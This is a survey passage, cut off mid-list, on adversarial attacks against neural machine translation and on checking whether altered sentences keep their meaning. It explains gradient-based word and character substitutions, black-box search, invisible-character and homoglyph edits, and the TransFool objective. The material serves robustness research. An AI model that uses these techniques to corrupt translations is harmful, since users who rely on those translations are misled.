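# Adversarial attacks on machine translation and the constraints that test whether meaning is preserved

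## What an adversarial example means in machine translation

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model fail while still meeting some stated conditions. In machine translation, the input is a sentence and the failure is a bad translation. Researchers construct such sentences to find where translation systems are brittle. The most important condition is that the altered sentence keeps the original meaning, because if the meaning changes, the translation should change too. People can judge whether the meaning is preserved, but this is slow and expensive. Attacks that produce thousands of sentences rely on automatic checks instead, using similarity scores for words, sentence encoders (models that turn a whole sentence into one vector), grammar checkers and language models.

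### How a translation system scores a sentence

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network that reads a sentence in one language, the source, and produces a sentence in another, the target, piece by piece. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, describes this as a search problem. For a given source sentence the model assigns a probability to every possible target sentence, and the system looks for the most probable one. There are far too many possible sentences to score each of them whole, so the model scores them a word at a time. If x is the source sentence and y₁ to y_l are the words of a translation y, then, as *Training Neural Machine Translation using Word Embedding-based Loss* (2018) sets out, the probability of the translation is a product:

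$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{l} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

One of Neubig's examples is the Japanese sentence "kare wa ringo wo tabeta", which means "he ate an apple". The model multiplies the probability of "he" given the Japanese by the probability of "ate" given the Japanese and "he", and continues through "apple" to an end-of-sentence marker. Since every word depends on the ones before it, a bad choice early in the sentence can lead to bad choices later.

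Most current systems work on tokens, which may be words or parts of words. The method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. After enough merges, a common word is one token, while a rare word stays in several fragments. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that an attacker's edit can change how the text splits, so swapping two letters may replace several tokens at once.

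A network computes with numbers, so a lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a vector whose values the model learns in training. In Michel and colleagues' two translation models, these vectors have 300 entries in one and 512 in the other. NMT systems learn separate tables for the source and target vocabularies, as *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation* (2014) explains. Because embeddings are continuous, an attacker can use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to a vector does the most harm, although the changed vector will almost never be the embedding of an actual token.

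In this report, x is the original source sentence and y is its reference translation, the human version that researchers score the system against. The system is f, so f(x) is its translation of x. The altered sentence is x′, and the system translates it as f(x′).

### Why translation is less forgiving than classification

The idea of adversarial examples comes from computer vision, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for anyone to see. Text has no equivalent because, as Michel and colleagues observe, a reader will generally notice even one changed character. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text classifiers, starts from the same problem. Attacks on text therefore aim to preserve meaning instead of being invisible.

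For a classifier, this condition is often easy to satisfy. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a film review that begins "Skip the film" and recommends buying the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" flips a sentiment classifier's prediction, but the review is as negative as before, so the new prediction is clearly wrong. The same edit changes the correct French translation from "le film" to "les films". Sentences with different meanings often share a sentiment label, but they hardly ever share a correct translation.

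(Preserved meaning does not always save the label either. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense and changes the right answer.)

Michel and colleagues show why evaluations of adversarial attacks need to consider the source side. Suppose an attack changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A competent system will translate the new sentence into something close to the opposite of the original reference. The attack would be rated highly successful if the score only measured distance from that reference, even though the system made no mistake. Michel and colleagues therefore require an adversarial example to preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. They note that earlier attacks on translation had mostly been evaluated on the target side alone.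 They recommend reporting both quantities, and adding them only where a single number is needed.

The fixed reference creates a problem because nobody writes a new human translation for x′ in these automatic evaluations. The score therefore compares f(x′) with the translation of a different sentence, which is legitimate only to the extent that x′ and x mean the same. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023), which presents an attack on NMT systems, states a slightly looser requirement that the two sentences be similar enough for the true translation of x′ to stay close to y. This wording can admit changes in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence calls Oregon "the most eager" participant in a road experiment that is enlisting 5,000 drivers. The attack replaces "Oregon" with "Quebec", and the French output then drops "the most eager".

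Losing that phrase is a fault, since nothing about Quebec justifies it. But the sentence no longer means the same thing, and some of the drop in the score comes from the system translating "Quebec" correctly. The example would not count under a strict reading of Michel and colleagues' criterion. It is still informative, but only to someone who reads the French and separates the two effects by hand.

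### A general definition and four classes of constraint

Morris and colleagues offer a definition that covers language tasks in general, though their own experiments attack classifiers. It starts from an input that the model handles correctly. A goal function G returns true or false according to whether the altered input has fooled the model f. Each constraint C₁ to C_n is also a true-or-false function (a Boolean function), and it compares the altered input with the original. The altered input is a successful adversarial example if all of them come out true:

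$$G(f, x') \;\wedge\; C_1(x, x') \;\wedge\; \cdots \;\wedge\; C_n(x, x')$$

The goal function is obvious for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, but researchers have to choose one for translation. Morris and colleagues mention changing every word of the translation or inserting a keyword into it. A large enough drop in a quality score could also count as success. Similarity is also a matter of degree, so a constraint needs a threshold, the score at which it accepts or rejects a sentence. Morris and colleagues found that stricter thresholds sharply reduced the attack success rate on text classifiers, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a successful example.

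They sort constraints into four classes and illustrate each with an altered version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Class | What it requires of x′ | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the same meaning as x | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | no new grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | few changed characters or words | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
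| Non-suspicion | no sign of tampering to a reader | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Two texts can overlap heavily and still differ in meaning. Levenshtein distance, a common measure of overlap, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "summer" to "winter" takes only four substitutions. The "gonna" version is further from Shakespeare's line but keeps its sense much better, so a limit on edit distance would admit the "winter" version first.

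The constraints an attack must meet depend on its use. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper has to keep the grammar correct. Non-suspicion varies with the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. It is unnecessary when readers know that a document has been doctored and do not mind. Attacks that misspell words need not produce grammatical text, and attacks that paraphrase need not keep the edit distance small.

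The semantic class is especially important in translation because it determines whether y is still a valid reference. Of the four altered lines, only "winter's day" clearly needs a new translation. A person can easily understand the line with "compares" and, with some effort, the one with "5umm3r's", so both are good tests of whether a system is robust to messy input.

### What the attacker knows and wants

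In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each embedding would affect the model's error. Michel and colleagues use these gradients to choose the word substitution expected to do the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, as a user of Google Translate does. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also try combining the two, computing gradients on a model they have access to and testing the resulting sentences on a black-box model.

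An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any sufficiently bad translation. A targeted attack must produce a particular output, such as a translation that contains the word "free" when nothing in the source has that meaning. The same distinction applies to classifiers, where a targeted attack must produce a chosen label and an untargeted attack can produce any label other than the original prediction.

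### Four scores

BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in one text, usually one to four words long, also occur exactly in another, and it penalizes output that is too short. In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, the reference is "This is from July, 1969" and the system's output is "This was in July 1969". If punctuation is ignored, three of the five output words occur in the reference, as does one of the four pairs ("July 1969"), but none of the triples do. The output is a fine translation, but BLEU can give a single sentence like this a low score.

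The chrF score makes the same kind of comparison on sequences of characters, and measures both how much of the output appears in the reference and how much of the reference appears in the output. It gives credit for the overlap between "film" and "films", which share most of their character sequences, while BLEU treats them as different words.

Neither score accounts for synonyms, and researchers now largely evaluate translation with learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that two of these, MetricX and COMET, agreed with human judges clearly better than BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF that adds short word sequences). For translation from Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU's agreement with the judges was close to random. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the field's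 main annual comparison, relies on learned metrics and on language models acting as judges, but uses chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where those metrics agreed poorly with one another. Michel and colleagues and Sadrizadeh and colleagues both report the damage from their attacks in overlap scores, so their figures have the same weakness.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors u and v by the angle between them:

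$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) score 1, (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. Attacks use it to compare the embeddings of two words or the vectors that a sentence encoder produces for two sentences. How well the score reflects similarity in meaning depends on how the encoder or embedding table arranges its vectors.

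Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, a model that assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Neubig defines it as the exponential of the average negative log probability per word:

$$\mathrm{ppl} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives each of four words a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the probability of one of those words drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 9. Researchers take low perplexity as a sign of fluent text, but it is only a rough sign, because a rare name in a correct sentence also raises perplexity.

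### Constraints, penalties and filters

An attack can use any of these scores in three places, and the literature is loose about the names.

A constraint, in the strict sense, applies during the search. The attack rejects any candidate that fails the test and keeps looking. Michel and colleagues' kNN attack may replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The attack always follows this rule, but the rule only tests whether the vectors are near each other, so a replacement can still change the meaning. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the attack replaced "pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), an allowed neighbour that destroys the sentence's meaning.

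A penalty discourages a bad score without forbidding it. TransFool minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the average log probability that the system gives to the tokens of the reference, a dissimilarity term with weight 20, and a language-model term with weight 1.8. The dissimilarity term averages one minus the cosine similarity over all token positions. If the attack replaces one token in a twenty-token sentence with another at a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average dissimilarity is 0.025, which adds 0.5 to the sum. Leaving the language-model term aside, the swap still lowers the sum if the typical probability of a reference token falls below about 61 per cent of what it was. Sadrizadeh and colleagues call the dissimilarity term a "similarity constraint", but it sets no minimum similarity, so enough damage to the translation can outweigh any dissimilarity.

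Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, make a related distinction between attacks on classifiers of text, network traffic and malware. Some attacks only minimise the distance from the original input. Others must also produce a feasible input, and an infeasible one fails however close it is to the original.

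A filter runs after the search and discards finished examples that fail a test. Morris and colleagues similarly checked the output of two existing attacks on classifiers, using a grammar checker and asking people whether the meaning had survived, but they did this to measure quality, not to discard examples. They then applied stricter checks at every step of the search.

Running the test during the search instead of after it can change the results, even when the test and the threshold stay the same. An attack typically stops at the first sentence that fools the model. If a filter then rejects that sentence, the attack fails on that input, even though another substitution might have fooled the model and passed the test. If the test ran during the search, the attack would skip the rejected sentence and could go on to find that substitution. Two studies can therefore use the same similarity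 threshold and still report success rates that aren't directly comparable.

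## Attacks that replace words or characters

Most attacks that edit a sentence directly follow the same loop. The attack chooses a position in the sentence, lists candidate replacements for the word or character there, scores each candidate by its expected damage to the translation, and substitutes the highest-scoring one. It then repeats the loop on the altered sentence until it reaches its edit limit, which might be three words or 20 per cent of the characters. The candidate list has the most influence on whether meaning is preserved, because the attack can only choose replacements from it. The scoring method largely determines how much computation the attack needs.

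Finding the most damaging substitution by trying every one is slow. A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words, the size in Michel and colleagues' word-based models, give about 800,000 possible single substitutions. An attacker would have to run the translation system on all of them, then repeat the process for the next word they replace.

### Scoring a substitution with the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a shortcut for attacking text classifiers, which Michel and colleagues use on translation systems. It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the model does worse. For a classifier, this is the usual training loss. Michel and colleagues use the sum, over the words of the reference translation, of log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the system gives to the correct next word. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises this loss by about 1.6, while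 lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it by about 0.1. The attack therefore gains most by disrupting words that the system was getting right. With the ordinary training loss, −log p, it would gain most by further lowering the probability of words that the system was already getting wrong.

Let w_i be the embedding of the word at position i and w′ the embedding of a candidate. With the rest of the sentence held fixed, a Taylor expansion of the loss around w_i gives

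$$L(w') = L(w_i) + [w' - w_i]\cdot\nabla_{w_i}L + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The term L(w_i) is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. The higher-order terms are small when w′ is close to w_i, and the attack ignores them. What remains is the first-order score:

$$[w' - w_i]\cdot\nabla_{w_i}L$$

HotFlip gives an equivalent formula for characters. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that character's entry and 0 everywhere else. It scores a change from a to b as the derivative of the loss with respect to b's entry minus the derivative with respect to a's. The two formulas give the same number because the one-hot vector only selects a row of the embedding table.

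Suppose that embeddings have two entries, that w_i = (1, 0), and that the gradient is (−0.5, 2).

| Candidate | w′ − w_i | Score | Cosine with w_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0.9, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.95 |
| b = (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3.0 | −0.71 |

An unconstrained attack chooses b. A nearest-neighbour rule allows only a, which points in almost the same direction as the original word. The score grows with distance, and b scores higher partly because it lies about seven times as far from w_i as a does. But the Taylor expansion is least reliable for distant points, so b's score of 3.0 is less trustworthy than a's. Michel and colleagues give this as a second reason, besides preserving meaning, for restricting the attack to neighbours.

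The calculation takes one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A single matrix multiplication then scores every word in the vocabulary at every position. This multiplication needs memory proportional to n|V|, where n is the sentence length and |V| is the vocabulary size. According to Michel and colleagues, it runs in no more time than the model already takes to score its output words.

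Finding the best set of several substitutions would mean checking every combination. Michel and colleagues instead substitute greedily, one word at a time. HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step. For r edits, it needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. A search that tested each possible edit by running the model would need on the order of brL|V| runs, where L is now the length of the text in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, ten edits, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 100 passes in each direction, while the search by trial needs 1.4 million runs.

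Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, changed one character in every word of a German test set and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, which they consider good enough for ranking edits. I would be a little more cautious about that figure, if only because both quantities are sums over the words of a sentence and so grow with its length. The attack has to rank candidates within one sentence, which is a different and probably harder task.

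### Nearest neighbours and what they mean

Michel and colleagues run this search in three versions. Unconstrained may substitute any word in the vocabulary, kNN may use only the word's ten nearest neighbours, and CharSwap may only misspell the word. In one example, Unconstrained replaced "pourquoi" ("why") with "construisant" ("building"), kNN replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), and CharSwap misspelled it as "Puorquoi", the only one of the three changes that preserved the meaning.

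The kNN attack assumes that words with similar vectors have similar meanings. "Interrogez" is related to asking questions, but relatedness is much weaker than synonymy. In another of the paper's examples, "Si seulement je pouvais me muscler aussi rapidement" ("If only I could build my muscle this fast"), kNN replaces "aussi" with "plsu", a misspelling of a different word, "plus" ("more"). On average, kNN still kept the source closer to the original than Unconstrained did.

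Antonyms are a particular danger because opposites occur in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close together. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that a user reported to Google in October 2020. Changing "win" to "lost" in a sentence about an election left the Chinese translation unchanged, so it still announced a victory. Scoring that translation against the old reference would show no drop in quality, even though the system had made a serious mistake.

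Stricter rules help preserve meaning, but fewer attacks succeed under them. For word substitutions, HotFlip requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and it does not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues could make a sentiment classifier misclassify only 41 reviews, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly, with one or two substitutions each. One of the 41 changes "good" to "terrific" in a negative review, which keeps the review negative but should change its translation.

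### Candidates from a language model

A language model can supply replacement words that fit the sentence, whereas embedding neighbours often don't fit. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) uses a language model this way in a method called AdvGen. AdvGen picks positions at random, up to a quarter of the words in most of the paper's experiments. For each position, a language model that uses the context on both sides lists the ten most probable words, and AdvGen chooses among them by gradient. It changes all the positions in parallel.

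AdvGen instead scores w′ by the cosine between w′ − w_i and the gradient, so only the direction of the change affects the score. In the worked example, a gets 0.997 and b gets 0.65, which reverses the ranking. The score still doesn't limit how far w′ can be from w_i.

Cheng and colleagues expect the language model to keep the replacement similar in meaning to the original, but the model measures how likely a word is in that position. In most sentences about meetings, "Tuesday" is about as likely as "Monday". Their opening example changes the Chinese for "he" to "she" in a sentence about a disabled person, which they call a minor change. The translation goes from "he is a handicapped person" to "one of her handicapped people". The new output is wrong, and "one of" is a translation error, but a correct translation would also have changed the pronoun, and the old reference says "he". This matters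 more than usual because AdvGen is meant to produce training data and pairs each altered sentence with the old reference.

### Searching without gradients

A black-box attacker has no access to gradients, so it must try candidate replacements. Zhang and colleagues' attack, Word Saliency speedup Local Search (WSLS), reduces the number of trials by keeping the candidate lists short. For each word, it takes the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space of a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words. A parser removes candidates that would break the grammar. The attack then tries every remaining candidate at every position, keeps the most damaging substitution, and repeats until it has replaced 20 per cent of the words.

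The local search tries to improve on that result. It undoes substitutions one at a time and tests whether a change elsewhere does more harm, with some random undoing so that it doesn't get stuck. To save time it looks first at words with high saliency, defined as

$$S(x, w_i) = 1 - P(w_i \mid \text{the rest of the sentence})$$

where the masked language model supplies the probability. A word that the model could easily have guessed, with a probability of 0.95, has a saliency of 0.05. Saliency doesn't depend on the translation system at all. It also tends to be high for names, figures and unusual terms, which are often the words that a substitution can least afford to touch.

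Zhang and colleagues measure damage by translating the altered sentence into the target language and back, then comparing the result with the altered sentence. Against a Transformer system (the standard modern architecture) on one Chinese test set, substituting words at random positions cut the round-trip BLEU score by 70.4 per cent on average and took 0.34 minutes per sentence. Choosing positions greedily increased the reduction to 95.3 per cent and took 2.87 minutes. The full WSLS method reached 96.2 per cent in 8.23 minutes. Without the saliency shortcut, the local search reached 96.6 per cent but took 25.47 minutes. Nearly all of the gain over random positions therefore comes from choosing them greedily, and the local search adds about one point. The altered sentences also reduced round-trip BLEU on two online translators that the attack had never queried, from 41.8 to about 18 on Baidu's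 and from 38.2 to about 15 on Bing's.

These figures measure how badly the systems handled the altered sentences, not whether the sentences kept their meaning. The parser can't detect a change from "win" to "lose", since both are verbs. In one example that Zhang and colleagues present as effective, the original sentence has a conference chairman saying that "high and new technologies" promoted development in Asia, Europe and America. The altered Chinese credits "high-level leadership" instead. The system also mistranslated the chairman's title, making him the head of a committee of China's legislature. But the example isn't a valid test in Michel and colleagues' sense, because the altered source makes a different claim from the original.

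*Attacking neural machine translations via hybrid attention learning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests the Hybrid Attentive Attack on English-to-Chinese systems. The attack focuses on choosing which words to change. It uses a translation model's attention, the weights that determine how much each source word contributes to each output word. If a source word receives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 across three output words, its total is 1.5. The attack combines these totals with similar ones from a language model's attention within the source sentence, then targets the words with the highest combined scores. The attacker trains both models separately, so the method needs no access to the victim model's internals.

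A masked language model then proposes replacements, and a sentence encoder is used to select the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. This selection aims only to preserve meaning and doesn't take the translation into account, on the assumption that any change to an influential word will harm it. On one test set, the attack cut BLEU by 47 to 55 per cent across Google's system, Baidu's and an academic one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.84 between original and altered sentences. However, Ni and colleagues compute that similarity with the same type of encoder that they used to select the sentences, so a weakness in the encoder would affect both the selection and the evaluation.

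### An attacker that learns

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent moves through the sentence from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with a nearby word in the embedding space. At the end it receives a reward for the relative fall in BLEU. A second network, the discriminator, predicts whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. The agent also earns a reward at each step for passing this check, and the training episode ends early if every sentence in the batch fails. Once trained, the agent can attack a new sentence without gradients or a reference translation.

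The discriminator is a learned constraint on meaning, but its training data weaken it somewhat. Its negative examples are sentences that the agent has altered, so a perfect synonym counts as a mismatch just as an antonym does. The discriminator therefore learns to recognise the agent's edits, which is the same as recognising changes in meaning only to the extent that the edits change meaning.

Zou and colleagues had human raters score how similar the altered Chinese sentences were to the originals, using Michel and colleagues' scale from 0 to 5. On this scale, 3 means that details differ, and 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural. The comparison below covers two Transformer systems, one that takes whole words as input and one that takes word fragments. The gradient search is Michel and colleagues' method with 20 per cent of tokens changed.

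| Attack | Whole words: BLEU | Whole words: rating | Fragments: BLEU | Fragments: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.16 | – | 44.06 | – |
| Gradient search | 33.46 | 3.23 | 35.52 | 3.88 |
| Zou and colleagues | 33.72 | 3.73 | 35.48 | 3.79 |
| Random noise | 29.68 | 1.39 | 34.44 | 1.45 |

Against the whole-word system, the learned attacker does as much damage as gradient search and preserves meaning half a point better. This advantage disappears on the system that reads word fragments, which is the more common design. Random spelling noise (bottom row) lowers that system's BLEU by only about one point more than the other attacks do, so the three would look about equally good on BLEU alone, but the noisy sentences have lost most of their meaning.

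### Typos and other character edits

Those ratings call into question the usual assumption behind character attacks, that people can read through typos. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, brought this assumption into translation research. They used errors that people make or might make, without gradients: swaps of two inner letters ("noise" to "nosie"), hits on a neighbouring key ("noide"), and real misspellings from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' essays. The BLEU scores for German-to-English translation fell as follows.

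| System | Clean | Swapped letters | Wrong key | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN (builds words from characters) | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char (works in characters throughout) | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus (reads word fragments) | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

These numbers are now of historical interest, since the systems date from 2017 and were trained only on clean text. The artificial errors were also very frequent, with a wrong key in every word and a letter swap in every word of four letters or more, while the real misspellings affected about 40 per cent of the German words. A German speaker had no trouble translating a passage with scrambled letters that the systems failed to translate.

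Zhang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both dismiss character attacks because, they say, spell checkers easily undo them. Belinkov and Bisk tested this on Google Translate, accepting the spell checker's first suggestion for every error. For German, real misspellings reduced BLEU from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, correction lowered BLEU from 12.3 to 11.2, apparently because the checker offered many possible word forms and its first choice was often wrong. The objection was therefore weaker at the time than its popularity suggests, though a better checker might do much better now.

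Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou chose character edits with the gradient-based first-order score instead of making typos at random. Their attack can substitute, insert or delete a character or swap two neighbouring ones. When every word was edited once, the gradient hardly helped. German-to-English BLEU fell to 4.94 with swaps chosen by gradient and to 4.74 with random ones. The systems were so brittle that random edits were enough to ruin the translations, and Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that attacks need more specific goals to be worth comparing.

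Two attacks change a chosen word in the translation. A controlled attack removes the word by maximising the loss on that word alone. A targeted attack replaces it with another by minimising the loss on the new word. Either attack succeeds if it changes the word and the rest of the translation stays close enough to the system's original output. For German, removing a word took an average of 1.9 character changes when the gradient guided the edits, against 6.5 when they were random. In one case, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" led the system to translate the word as "psychopath".

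The attack must not produce a word in the vocabulary. Otherwise it could change "nacht" ("night") to "nackt" ("naked"), and a translation of the new word would be correct. CharSwap follows the same rule, swapping inner letters until the result is not in the system's vocabulary and repeating the last letter if that fails. A system that processes whole words replaces every such misspelling with the same "unknown" token, so the attack mostly tests how that system handles a missing word.

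Character edits can produce non-words that readers cannot decipher. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" to turn "competition" into "throwaway" in the translation, and no reader could recover the German word from that string. Names are also vulnerable, since someone who sees "Afuiguste" has little chance of knowing that it was "Auguste". The human evidence that character edits preserve meaning comes mainly from classification. Crowd workers sorting news stories by topic were right 87.5 per cent of the time on clean text and 85.7 per cent on HotFlip's altered text. People can identify a sports story without understanding every word, so this result is weak evidence about whether a translator could understand the altered text well enough to translate it.

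The effect of random noise also depends on the language. At the same rate of noise, Zou and colleagues' raters scored noisy text about 1.4 in Chinese but 2.3 to 2.4 in English. Many Chinese words have only one or two characters, so when one changes, readers have little left to guess the word from.

### Changes that a reader cannot see

Some character edits do not affect readability because they leave the displayed text unchanged. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters with no width, such as the zero-width space. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 invisible characters that an attacker can insert into a sentence, and *Invisible Threats* (2023) reports that such insertions made Google Translate produce wrong results.

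*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider range of edits. The version of its attack in TextAttack, a software library, uses four kinds: invisible characters; homoglyphs, which look the same but have different codes, like the Latin and Cyrillic "a"; control characters that change the order in which text appears; and control characters that delete a neighbouring character when the text is displayed. It searches by differential evolution, a black-box method that keeps a population of candidate edits and recombines the best ones, and it can be set to minimise BLEU. *Bad Characters* reports that the attacks work on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applies the attack to fact-checking, explains that the unfamiliar characters break up the tokens, so the model receives unknown symbols or the wrong word fragments.

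These edits preserve the meaning completely for a human reader, which no word substitution can guarantee. An automatic filter processes the character codes rather than the displayed text, so it may reject a sentence that looks identical to the original. The fault these edits expose is also mostly in how a system prepares its input. Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the text before it reaches the model, which would not stop a substitution such as "interrogez".

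## Attacks that optimise similarity and fluency together with the damage

Word-replacement attacks change one position at a time and try to preserve meaning mainly by limiting the candidate words. An attack can instead combine damage, similarity and fluency in a single loss function and adjust every token at once to lower it. It moves the sentence's embedding vectors, then projects them back to real tokens by replacing each moved vector with the nearest one in the embedding table. The result depends heavily on which model's embedding space defines "nearest".

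### Seq2Sick

An early attack of this kind is *Seq2Sick* (2018), by Minhao Cheng, Jinfeng Yi and colleagues. (The Cheng of AdvGen is a different person.) It has two possible goals: an output that shares no word with the original output at the same position, or an output that contains chosen keywords. Both losses use logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. Let z_{i,j} be the logit of word j at output position i, and let s_i be the word that originally stood there. The loss for a non-overlapping output is

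$$\sum_i \max\Big(-\epsilon,\; z_{i,s_i} - \max_{j \neq s_i} z_{i,j}\Big)$$

If the original word has a logit of 8 and its strongest rival has 6, the position adds 2 to the sum. Once the rival leads by ε, the position stays at −ε and further damage there earns nothing, so the gradient comes only from positions where the original word still wins or is too close behind. The loss for a single keyword t reverses the comparison and needs only one position to succeed:

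$$\min_i \max\Big(-\epsilon,\; \max_{j \neq t} z_{i,j} - z_{i,t}\Big)$$

A further term, the group lasso, penalises the sum of the lengths of the changes to each word vector. This tends to leave most vectors unchanged, so the attack alters only a few words.

Seq2Sick measures distance and projects in the translation system's own embedding space. Sadrizadeh and colleagues consider this its main weakness because that space does not capture similarity between tokens well. In their test, Seq2Sick turned a sentence about Oregon enlisting drivers into one that begins "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments".

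### TransFool's objective

TransFool also uses gradient projection, but it borrows a language model's embeddings to judge similarity. It looks for

$$x' = \arg\min\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{Adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Sim} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}\big]$$

with α = 20 and β = 1.8. The first term is the average log probability of the l tokens of the reference translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Adv} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p_f(y_i \mid x', y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

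This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Unlike Michel and colleagues' loss, it therefore rewards the attack most for words that the system already gets wrong. Each probability is also calculated as if the system had translated everything correctly up to that point. A low value of the term therefore doesn't guarantee a bad translation, so the attack has to check the actual output separately.

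The second term compares the k tokens of the two sentences position by position, where v_i and v′_i are language-model embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Sim} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_i'}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_i'\|}\Big)$$

Because of this pairing, TransFool can only substitute tokens, not insert or delete them. Sadrizadeh and colleagues want few substitutions, but a count of changed tokens has no useful gradient, so they add up the distances instead. The sum is the same for five swaps at a cosine similarity of 0.9 as for one at 0.5. It also ignores context, since each vector depends only on its own token. Replacing "Oregon" with "Quebec" adds the same distance in a sentence about road taxes as in one about the capital of Oregon.

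The third term is the average negative log probability of the altered sentence under the language model g:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_g(v_i' \mid v_1', \ldots, v_{i-1}')$$

The fluency term equals the logarithm of the language model's perplexity. Doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 to the term and about 1.25 to the objective, as much as two and a half token swaps at a cosine similarity of 0.5 in a twenty-token sentence. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that raising β, the weight on the fluency term, weakened the influence of the similarity term. The attack then succeeded more often, but its sentences were less similar to the originals.

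### Connecting the two embedding spaces

The attack moves the translation system's embeddings, e_i, but two of the three terms need the language model's embeddings, v_i. Sadrizadeh and colleagues take a language model with the architecture of GPT-2 and replace its embedding table with a fully connected layer, a trainable matrix that converts one vector into the other:

$$v_i = FC(e_i)$$

They train the layer and the language model together on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to predict the next token. After training, the damage, similarity and fluency terms are all functions of the same vectors, so a single gradient covers all three. The language model also uses the translation system's tokens, which avoids converting between vocabularies. However, each new victim system needs its own layer and language model.

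### The search

Starting from the embeddings of the original sentence, TransFool repeats four steps.

1. It computes the gradient of the objective and moves every vector a small distance against it, with a step size of 0.016.
2. It converts the moved vectors with the FC layer. At each position it then picks the vocabulary token whose converted embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the moved one.
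3. If the resulting sentence is new, the attack stores it and continues from that sentence's embeddings. If the sentence has come up before, the attack ignores it and continues from the unprojected vectors.
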